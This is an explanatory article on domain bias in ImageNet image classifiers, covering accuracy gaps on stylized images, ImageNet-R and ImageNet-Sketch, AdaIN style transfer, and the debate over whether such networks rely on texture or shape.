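# Domain bias in ImageNet classifiers: why they misread stylized and out-of-domain images, and what this does to surrogate-model attacks

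## What is domain bias in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the best-known collection of examples, ImageNet, consists almost entirely of photographs. A classifier trained on ImageNet is much less accurate on paintings, sketches and cartoons of the same objects. This dependence on one kind of image is called domain bias, where a domain is a set of images made in the same way and similar in style, such as photographs or sketches.

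An ImageNet classifier will often recognise a king penguin in a photograph but not in a cartoon with flat patches of black, white and orange, even though king penguin is one of its classes. A person who knows the bird from photographs will also recognise the cartoon. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) uses king penguin as an example class because it occurs both in ImageNet and in ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 renditions (paintings, cartoons, toys and other non-photographic depictions). *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, cites evidence that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and that some other primates can recognise shapes in line drawings too.

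### ImageNet and its accuracy measures

The full ImageNet collection held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, sorted under 21,841 concepts. Research on classifiers mostly uses a smaller selection from an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. "ImageNet" usually means this selection. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Many classes are more specific than everyday words, such as the 120 that are breeds of dog.

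The organisers found candidate pictures by entering class names, in several languages, into image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the object. The labels are good. The organisers found five errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand. But they deliberately kept the range of visual styles narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues report that annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 1.2% of the training images are nevertheless renditions, such as paintings and drawings.

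An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 scores for each picture, one per class, and turns them into percentages that add up to 100. In an example from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, was given a photograph of a cat and assigned 71.1% to tabby cat, 17.3% to grey fox and 3.3% to Siamese cat.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. If the correct label for that cat were Siamese cat, the classifier would be wrong by the top-1 measure and right by the top-5 measure. The organisers allowed five guesses because each image has only one label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains a strawberry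 and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". The picture doesn't indicate which fruit the annotators chose, so a classifier was allowed to list both.

Top-1 and top-5 accuracy ranked the competition entries in the same order, but their values differ a lot. Random guessing among 1,000 classes, for example, gives 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5 accuracy. Comparing a top-5 figure from one experiment with a top-1 figure from another is therefore not very informative.

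### Domain bias as a gap in error

A formula needs a stricter notion of domain than "a common look". *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey, defines a domain as data drawn from a joint distribution $P_{XY}$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$: roughly, a rule for how often each picture turns up with each label. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the terms source domain for the one that supplies the training data and target domain for the one where the classifier has to work. Write $S$ for the source, $T$ for a target with the same classes, $h$ for the classifier, and $\ell$ for a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The domain bias of $h$ is then

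$$B(h; S \to T) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The two terms are the expected error on the target domain and on the source domain. Researchers estimate each one from images that the classifier did not see in training. With this loss, $B$ is accuracy on photographs minus accuracy on the other domain. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, measured a top-1 error of 7.9% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs from 200 classes and 63.9% on renditions of the same classes, so $B$ is 56.0 percentage points.

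Accuracy must be compared on the same classes to isolate the effect of domain. *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports a ResNet-50 that learned 100 ImageNet classes from 500 photographs each. It scored 77.1% on photographs and 21.1% on sketches of the same 100 classes, coincidentally another gap of 56.0 points. It scored 30.8% on ImageNet-R, which contains only 19 of those 100 classes. Subtracting 30.8 from 77.1 would therefore mix the effect of domain with any difference in difficulty between those 19 classes and the other 81. Accuracy also depends on which answers the model may give. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts a model's predictions on ImageNet-R to the 200 classes in the test set, while *Fast and Useful* lets the classifier pick any class it knows, which is harder.

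A classifier can have a small gap and still perform poorly, so the two error rates matter as well as their difference. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 after adversarial training, in which the network learns from versions of its training images deliberately altered to mislead it. Its gap was only 43.5 points, but its error rates were higher on both photographs (25.1%) and renditions (68.6%).

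The boundaries between domains are also unclear. For example, ImageNet-R deliberately includes plush toys, even though a picture of a plush penguin is a photograph. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted images by texture, counting those with fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. They kept a separate group for collages and other mixed cases. By that standard, at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R, and in several other test sets, belonged to the wrong domain. Stray natural images probably make a rendition test easier for an ImageNet classifier, so published gaps may be somewhat too small.

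### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Accuracy can fall without any change of domain. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs meant to reproduce the original validation set. The 100-class network in *Fast and Useful* scored 66.1% on it, 11.0 points below its score on its own validation photographs. That drop is far smaller than the 56.0 points the same network lost on sketches.

A corrupted image is still a photograph, though a damaged one. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes as 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five levels of severity. A light blur leaves a penguin's feathers partly visible, but a sketch may never have included them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes sketches as images that lose most colour and texture but keep the object's shape. Stylized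 images are a borderline case. They start as photographs, like corrupted images, but an algorithm replaces the colours and textures of the whole picture with those of another style, so it makes sense to treat them as a separate domain.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier fail. For example, *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Ge, Liu et al., 2023) limits the change in each pixel value to 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the result still looks like the original photograph to a person. A cartoon differs from a photograph far more than that, and it isn't drawn to fool a classifier.

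Accuracy can also fall when only the class frequencies change. A joint distribution factors as $P_{XY} = P_Y \, P_{X|Y}$, where $P_Y$ gives how common each class is and $P_{X|Y}$, which the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) calls the class-conditional distribution, gives what pictures of that class look like. Going from photographs to cartoons changes $P_{X|Y}$, but a change in $P_Y$ alone can lower accuracy too. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of penguins and 50% of terriers right. It scores 70% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 58% if terriers make up four fifths of the test, even if the pictures of each class look the same as before. $B$ would include those 12 points, so measuring domain bias cleanly requires similar class frequencies in both domains or averaging the per-class accuracies.

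"Bias" can also mean social bias, which a dataset has if it leaves out some groups of people or shows them in a distorted way. Domain bias is a separate problem, because a classifier of teapots and lorries can have a large domain bias even if its training images contain no people.

The last source of confusion is that Ge and colleagues use "domain bias" in two senses. The first is the one above, a model's failure to generalise from its training domain to others. The second is the difference between two networks that end up as different functions because their architectures, or the random events in their training, were different. They need the second sense because they study attacks in which someone computes an adversarial example on one model and tries it on another.

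The accuracy a network loses on other domains does not determine how much it differs from another network. Two exact copies of a network may both fail on every cartoon, though they do not differ at all. Two networks may also have the same accuracy gap between photographs and sketches but misclassify different images. Below, domain bias means lost accuracy on other domains unless the text states otherwise.

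### How style transfer works

A sketch of a penguin differs from a photograph of one in more than style. The sketch may show a different pose, have no background, or leave out a foot. Style transfer gives a closer comparison because it changes the look of a single photograph and leaves the objects where they were.

The method rests on a finding by Gatys and colleagues, which Huang and Belongie (2017) summarise in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. The inner layers of an image network hold information about both content and style, and an algorithm can change one while largely keeping the other. Content is, loosely, what is in the image and where, and style is the colours, textures and brushwork. Gatys and colleagues adjusted an image's pixels step by step until its content features matched those of a photograph and its style features matched those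 of a painting. This works for any painting but is slow. Huang and Belongie replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a single pass through a network, and their method has three stages.

An encoder made of the early layers of the image network VGG-19 first converts the photograph and the painting into feature maps. A feature map is a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly a visual pattern, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, appears at each place in the picture.

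The next stage is adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. For each channel it computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over all places in the grid. It then gives the photograph's channel $x$ the mean and standard deviation of the painting's channel $y$:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

Finally, a second network, the decoder, turns the altered feature maps back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. They penalised it when the features of its output differed from the AdaIN result, and when the channel means and standard deviations differed from those of the painting.

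For example, suppose a channel has four positions, with values 2, 2, 6, 6 in the photograph (mean 4, standard deviation 2) and 7, 13, 13, 7 in the painting (mean 10, standard deviation 3). The photograph's 2 is one standard deviation below its mean, so the formula changes it to $10 - 3 = 7$. Its 6 is one standard deviation above, so it becomes $10 + 3 = 13$. The output, 7, 7, 13, 13, keeps the photograph's low-low-high-high layout but has the painting's mean and standard deviation. The painting's own layout is lost. If the channel represents brushstrokes, the new picture has as many of them as the painting, arranged along the contours of the photograph.

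A setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the style. The decoder receives $(1-\alpha)$ times the photograph's original features plus $\alpha$ times the AdaIN output. At $\alpha = 0$ the decoder is meant to rebuild the photograph, and at $\alpha = 1$ it applies the style in full. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the four values above would be 4.5, 4.5, 9.5, 9.5.

Huang and Belongie offer some evidence that two numbers per channel, the mean and variance, can capture a style. An earlier kind of style-transfer network learned faster when it normalised each image's channels separately than when it normalised over a whole batch. That advantage remained when they gave all the training images the same contrast, but it shrank a good deal when they gave them all the same style. This suggests that per-image normalisation works largely by removing style. The two numbers still capture style only approximately. Huang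 and Belongie note that mean and variance are the most basic statistics and that richer ones might transfer style better.

AdaIN's speed made it useful for measuring domain bias. In Huang and Belongie's timings, the iterative method took about 14 seconds for a small image and AdaIN took 0.027 seconds. At those speeds, stylizing all of ImageNet's training images on one graphics card would take about 210 days with the iterative method and less than ten hours with AdaIN. Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN at $\alpha = 1$ to build Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434.

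Ge and colleagues stylize images with conditional instance normalisation, which has the same form as AdaIN but takes the scale and shift from learned parameters instead of taking $\sigma(y)$ and $\mu(y)$ from a painting. Their network sets these parameters from a vector of random numbers, so no particular painting is involved. They also fine-tune the network so that several ImageNet classifiers still recognise the results, a step not used for Stylized-ImageNet. Accuracy measured on one kind of stylized image therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

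## How much accuracy is lost on stylized and drawn images?

Geirhos and colleagues measured the loss on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) in 2018. They trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet and another on SIN, then tested both networks on both kinds of image. Their top-5 accuracies were:

| | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on SIN |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Trained on SIN | 82.6% | 79.0% |

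The network trained on photographs lost 76.5 points when the same pictures reappeared in the styles of random paintings. Unfamiliar style explains only part of that. Stylization also destroys detail that helps to identify an object, so SIN is harder than ImageNet even for a network trained on it. The score of the SIN-trained network on SIN makes it possible to separate the two effects:

$$\underbrace{92.9-16.4}_{76.5} \;=\; \underbrace{(92.9-79.0)}_{13.9} \;+\; \underbrace{(79.0-16.4)}_{62.6}$$

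Accuracy still falls by 13.9 points when the classifier is trained and tested on stylized images. The other 62.6 points, about four fifths of the total loss, come from training on photographs instead of stylized images.

This split assumes that a ResNet-50 can't do better than 79.0% on SIN, which may be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues stylized each photograph only once and trained the network for 60 passes through the data. If more styles per photograph or a better training schedule raised the score to 84.0%, for example, the split would become 8.9 and 67.6 points.

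The 79.0% figure may also be too high, because Geirhos and colleagues started the SIN network from weights already trained on ImageNet, which gave better results than training from scratch. A network trained only on stylized images would probably score lower on SIN, and the change of domain would then account for a smaller share of the loss.

AdaIN also generated both the SIN training images and the test images, using styles from the same collection of paintings. Some of the 62.6 points may therefore come from learning the traces that AdaIN leaves in a picture, and training on stylized images may recover less accuracy on real paintings.

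How much of the loss remains after training on SIN also depends on the network. BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50 that classifies an image from patches of 9 × 9 pixels and can't use their arrangement. It scored 70.0% on ImageNet and 1.4% on SIN. Training on SIN raised its SIN score only to 10.0%, so 60.0 of the 68.6 lost points remained. The 13.9 points therefore describe how hard SIN is for a ResNet-50, and the same images can be much harder for a different network.

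The SIN-trained ResNet-50 scored higher on photographs (82.6%) than on the stylized images it was trained for (79.0%), so its domain bias is −3.6 points. The value is negative because photographs are easier to classify, and any gap between two domains includes such a difference in difficulty. The training still mattered, since the network trained on photographs scored 10.3 points higher on photographs than the SIN-trained one.

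How much accuracy is lost also depends on the stylization method and how accuracy is scored. Ge and colleagues, for instance, measured a drop in accuracy from 91.45% to 30.52% on images stylized by a different network.

### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

People made the renditions in ImageNet-R, so the images don't share the artifacts of a single algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues collected most of them from Flickr by searching for class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk selected the images that showed the right object. Graduate students then rechecked the labels and removed images that fitted more than one label.

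The test set covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because some objects are rarely drawn. Renditions of radiators, for example, were harder to find than renditions of strawberries. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted classes distinct enough that confusing two of them would be an egregious mistake. With all 1,000 classes, annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier, and many labels would have been unreliable.

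This selection makes the usual ImageNet score a misleading baseline. A ResNet-50 scores 36.1% on ImageNet-R, 56.0 points below its ImageNet score on the same 200 classes. Its top-1 score on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is only about 76%, so using that as the baseline gives a loss of about 40 points and understates the true loss by more than a quarter. The 1,000-class score is lower than the 200-class score because the full test includes hard distinctions between similar breeds and has more possible wrong answers.

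*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which was designed to match the ImageNet validation set. It has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, so a network's score can be compared directly with its usual ImageNet accuracy. Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name, allowed only black-and-white results, took 100 pictures per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. Where fewer than 50 pictures were left, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the number of different drawings varies by class.

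The baseline, AlexNet (2012), scored 12.0% top-1 and 24.8% top-5 accuracy. Its errors included labelling a tricycle a safety pin with 51% confidence and an Afghan hound a mop with 74%.

Networks with similar accuracy on these sketches can also make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared AlexNet with a version they had trained further to rely less on small patches of the image. The modified version scored 13.1%, about one percentage point higher than AlexNet. Both networks classified 5,025 sketches correctly, but only one of them was correct on another 2,715. AlexNet got 1,098 of those right, and the modified version got 1,617.

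*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports that a ResNet-50 with the original training scored 76.2% top-1 on ImageNet and 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, a loss of 52.1 points. Among 47 other ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet alone but by different methods, the best scores were 32.6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 46.8% on ImageNet-R.

Accuracy on photographs is a weak predictor of these scores. One of the 48 networks was trained with DINO, which learns visual features without labels, and used labels only to train its final classification step. It scored 75.3% on photographs, within a point of the original ResNet-50, but 18.8% on sketches, more than five points below ResNet-50.

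The losses on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are similar, but they aren't independent measurements because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates and completely black images before adding the drawings. Both collections are test sets without matching training sets, so we can't train an equivalent of the SIN-trained ResNet-50 to separate the effects of domain and difficulty in the 56.0- and 52.1-point losses.

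### Recent scores

Newer networks do better than ResNet-50, but their scores depend heavily on their training data. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) compares ConvFormer-B36, which has 100 million parameters, with CPolyNeXt-B, which has 40 million and uses polynomials instead of the usual activation functions. The table below groups both with the models trained only on ImageNet, an inference from their design as ordinary image classifiers.

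CLIP learned from images and captions collected from the web. It classifies a picture by choosing the class whose short text matches it most closely, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels (zero-shot classification). *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* also tests more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP or its predictions using unlabelled test images. The table includes the methods with the highest scores on ImageNet-R (TPS) and ImageNet-Sketch (OnZeta).

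| Model | Metric | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained only on ImageNet** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | Top-1 | 77.1% | 30.8% (19 classes) | 21.1% | *Fast and Useful* |
| ConvFormer-B36 | Top-1 | – | 51.1% | 39.5% | *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* |
| CPolyNeXt-B | Top-1 | – | 52.0% | 40.0% | *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* |
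| **Pretrained on web-scale data** | | | | | |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | Top-1 | 66.7% | 74.0% | 46.1% | *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with TPS | Top-1 | 70.3% | 79.3% | 50.3% | *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 with OnZeta | Top-1 | 71.1% | 75.5% | 52.1% | *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* |

CLIP scores higher on the renditions in ImageNet-R than on ImageNet photographs, but ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-Sketch allows a fairer comparison because it covers all 1,000. Zero-shot CLIP loses 20.6 points between photographs and sketches, compared with 52.1 for the original ResNet-50, though CLIP starts from a lower score on photographs.

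That smaller loss doesn't show that CLIP generalises better to domains it has never seen, because its large collection of web images probably included many drawings and paintings, while ImageNet contains very few. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same problem with a ResNeXt-101, a large relative of ResNet, pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 75.8%, compared with 42.5% without the Instagram images. People post a lot of art on Instagram, so the researchers couldn't tell whether renditions were a new domain for that network.

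The advantage of web-scale data also varies by test set. Zero-shot CLIP is 22 points ahead of CPolyNeXt-B on ImageNet-R but only 6 points ahead on sketches.

### Why the test sets are not interchangeable

A network can do very well on one of these test sets and still do badly on the others. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the SIN-trained ResNet-50 from Geirhos and colleagues with the original, ImageNet-trained one. On SIN, they measured top-1 accuracy on a version with 16 broad categories, such as bird and truck. This is why the original network scored 37.1% there, higher than its 16.4% top-5 accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

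| ResNet-50, top-1 accuracy | SIN, 16 categories | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 37.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Trained on SIN | 90.9% | 40.2% | 30.1% |

Training on SIN raised accuracy on SIN by 53.8 points, but by only 4.0 on renditions and 6.0 on sketches. Across all 48 networks, scores on most of the test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, rose and fell together, but SIN scores were largely unrelated to the rest. A loss measured on SIN is therefore poor evidence of how a network will do on cartoons, and vice versa.

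SIN differs from the other two because an algorithm made it. AdaIN gives the whole picture, including the sky behind a bird, the statistics of one painting. The SIN-trained network coped better than the ordinary network with almost every kind of distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried, but worse with blur, which removes fine detail. They suspect that AdaIN gives SIN too much fine detail and too many sharp edges, which may explain the trouble with blur.

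ImageNet-Sketch images lack colour, but losing colour alone lowers accuracy only a little. Wang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was roughly 92% on the original photographs and 87.7% on greyscale versions, but fell to 62.8% when the colours were inverted, as in a photographic negative. Most of the loss on sketches must therefore have other causes, such as the missing shading, surface detail and background.

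Renditions can keep an object's colour but change its shape and surroundings. A cartoon penguin may have an enormous head, an origami penguin has no curves, and a penguin in a tattoo is surrounded by skin instead of ice. Renditions have no matching photographs with the same pose and layout, so *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* has to use photographs of other objects from the same 200 classes as its baseline for ImageNet-R.

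Wang and colleagues also report results on PACS, a smaller collection with seven classes in four domains. AlexNet, trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, scored 87.7% on photographs, 63.3% on art paintings, 63.1% on cartoons and 54% on sketches. Accuracy therefore also depends on the kind of hand-made picture. The losses are smaller than on ImageNet-Sketch, but PACS is a much easier task and the training images included other kinds of art.

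### How well people do

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and four ImageNet-trained networks on the same images. People saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The noise was meant to interrupt further processing in the brain, making the comparison fairer to networks that pass an image through their layers only once.

People and networks recognised almost all of the photographs in both colour and greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was even larger on outlines made by an edge-detection program. The networks had a small advantage because the experiment used only photographs that all four of them classified correctly. Only ten people saw the silhouettes, and another ten saw the outlines. The experiment also didn't measure human accuracy on SIN with its 1,000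 classes, so there is no human figure to compare with the 16.4%.

People no longer outperform every model. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports 85,120 trials with 90 people on a wide range of unusual images. The best models scored higher than people on most of the test sets, although people and models still made different errors. Some of those models had trained on as many as a billion images, and the people again saw each image only briefly, so they might have done better with more time.

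Mechanical Turk workers and graduate students checked ImageNet-R's labels and confirmed that each picture showed its object, so people can evidently recognise the objects in nearly all of them. But the workers only had to confirm a class that the search had already suggested. Choosing the right name from 200 is harder, and people would presumably make some mistakes, especially with unfamiliar animals.

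## Do the classifiers fail because they rely on texture?

The best-known explanation for these losses is that ImageNet classifiers recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur, feathers or brickwork, and make little use of shape. On this view, a cartoon penguin is hard to classify because it has no feathers, and a stylized one because brushstrokes replace the feathers. Geirhos and colleagues called this the texture hypothesis, and their test of it became the standard way to measure how a classifier weighs shape against texture. Several groups have since criticised the test, and one of them also rejects the hypothesis.

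There was already some evidence against the usual assumption that a network's early layers detect edges and its later layers combine them into wheels and windows, and eventually into a car. Gatys and colleagues, for example, had reduced a network's feature maps to statistics that describe texture but not position. A simple classifier using those statistics was almost as accurate as the original network.

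Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. A picture crammed with bottles therefore counts as a texture, although a single bottle is an object. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The obvious test is to remove the texture and see whether a network still recognises the object. Networks score poorly on silhouettes and outlines, as the texture hypothesis predicts. But Geirhos and colleagues didn't rely on these results, because such pictures look so unlike the photographs the networks were trained on that even a network that relied entirely on shape might fail on them.

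They therefore made images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category, such as a close-up of elephant skin. The researchers combined them using the slow, iterative style transfer of Gatys and colleagues instead of AdaIN. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture categories were the same.

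One image combines the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to Indian elephant and 26.4% to indri, a kind of lemur. None of its top three classes was a cat.

Ten people took part in the main condition. Their instructions were to click on the category they saw, and mentioned neither shape nor texture. Geirhos and colleagues then calculated a shape bias for the people and for each of four networks:

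$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The formula ignores answers that match neither.

The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks had correctly classified every source picture before the style transfer, so they could recognise each shape and texture in its original form.

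Two more groups of ten people saw the same images. The group told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like the first group. The group told to ignore shape still often chose the shape category, which suggests that people find shape hard to ignore.

### What small patches can do

The texture hypothesis also requires that texture be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. BagNet-9, the modified ResNet-50 that sees only small patches, shows that such patches are nearly enough. It belongs to a family of networks built by Brendel and Bethge, and Geirhos and colleagues also tested two versions with larger patches. The top-5 accuracies were:

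| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on SIN |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The score on photographs is high given that a 9 × 9 patch covers less than 0.2% of a standard 224 × 224 image. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the low scores on SIN that stylization removes the local texture cues and forces a network to combine information from distant parts of the picture.

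That conclusion fits the smallest patches best. The 33-pixel BagNet still reaches 48.9% on SIN, so stylized patches of that size contain a fair amount of information about the class. BagNets show that an ordinary ResNet-50 could classify most photographs from small patches, but it may have learned to use larger structures as well. A small patch can also contain part of a contour, such as the tip of a beak, so local features aren't necessarily texture.

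### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the cue-conflict experiment favoured texture when testing networks and shape when testing people.

Burgert and colleagues mainly object that the texture cue contains more than texture. In one image with the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs, parts of chairs are still recognisable, so a network that labels the image "chair" may be responding to the contour of a chair leg. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as shape, while Geirhos and colleagues define texture in a way that includes a picture full of chairs, even though each chair has its own shape.

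Style transfer also covers the whole picture, including the white background. An image of an aeroplane with a clock texture has pieces of clock all over the background, but only one aeroplane. Since these networks pool evidence from every part of an image, a larger share of the evidence supports the texture class.

There is good evidence that the background texture in cue-conflict images affects how much shape bias a model shows. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the background texture masked out. Shape bias rose substantially across the models, although the objects' shapes were unchanged. For ordinary networks, masking the background raised shape bias about as much as training on stylized images does. In an earlier control experiment, Geirhos and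 colleagues filled silhouettes with the texture of another class and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker there, though the researchers found those images harder to interpret.

The last complaint is that people answered by clicking on simple silhouettes of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their study, but they didn't compare silhouettes and names on the same images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

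The high human score of 95.9% probably reflects a preference for shape, but also that people often can't make out the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Agreement between them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

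Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that gets 80% and 20% right. A network's shape bias can rise because it gets worse at recognising textures, without getting better at recognising shapes.

They also object that the experiment allows only 16 answers, whereas the networks normally choose among 1,000 classes. Using the full set barely changes ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 22% with 16 categories and just under 20% with all 1,000 classes, but it has a large effect on accuracy. When Kim and colleagues let a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from the full set, the top answer matched the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in most of them.

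Geirhos and colleagues chose cue-conflict images partly because they expected these images to have the statistics of natural images and so avoid the problem with silhouettes and outlines. The low scores suggest that cue-conflict images are out-of-domain too, so a network's preference on them may differ from its preference on photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring how much accuracy a network loses when an image lacks a cue, instead of setting two cues against each other. They took 50 images for each of the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

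- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which are about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, a kind of blur that smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

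Twenty people and twelve networks classified the images. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals, for the people and seven of the networks. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information among all of them.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
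|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

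The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 83% with disrupted global shape, but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

Some newer networks are much less sensitive to shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, and CLIP did almost as well as people. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did slightly worse than the standard ResNet-50.

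The figures depend on how the researchers scored the networks. They counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36% on the 6 × 6 grid, and ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75%, close to the human figure. Under either rule, losing local shape reduced accuracy the most.

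### Do blurring and shuffling isolate the cues?

The comparison between 80% and 28% isn't fair, because the filter removed much less texture than the shuffling removed shape. Burgert and colleagues measured both effects on 800 ImageNet images, estimating texture from fine variations in brightness and shape from how well the edges matched those of the original. The filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. ResNet-50 may have done better with the filter partly because about half of the texture was still there.

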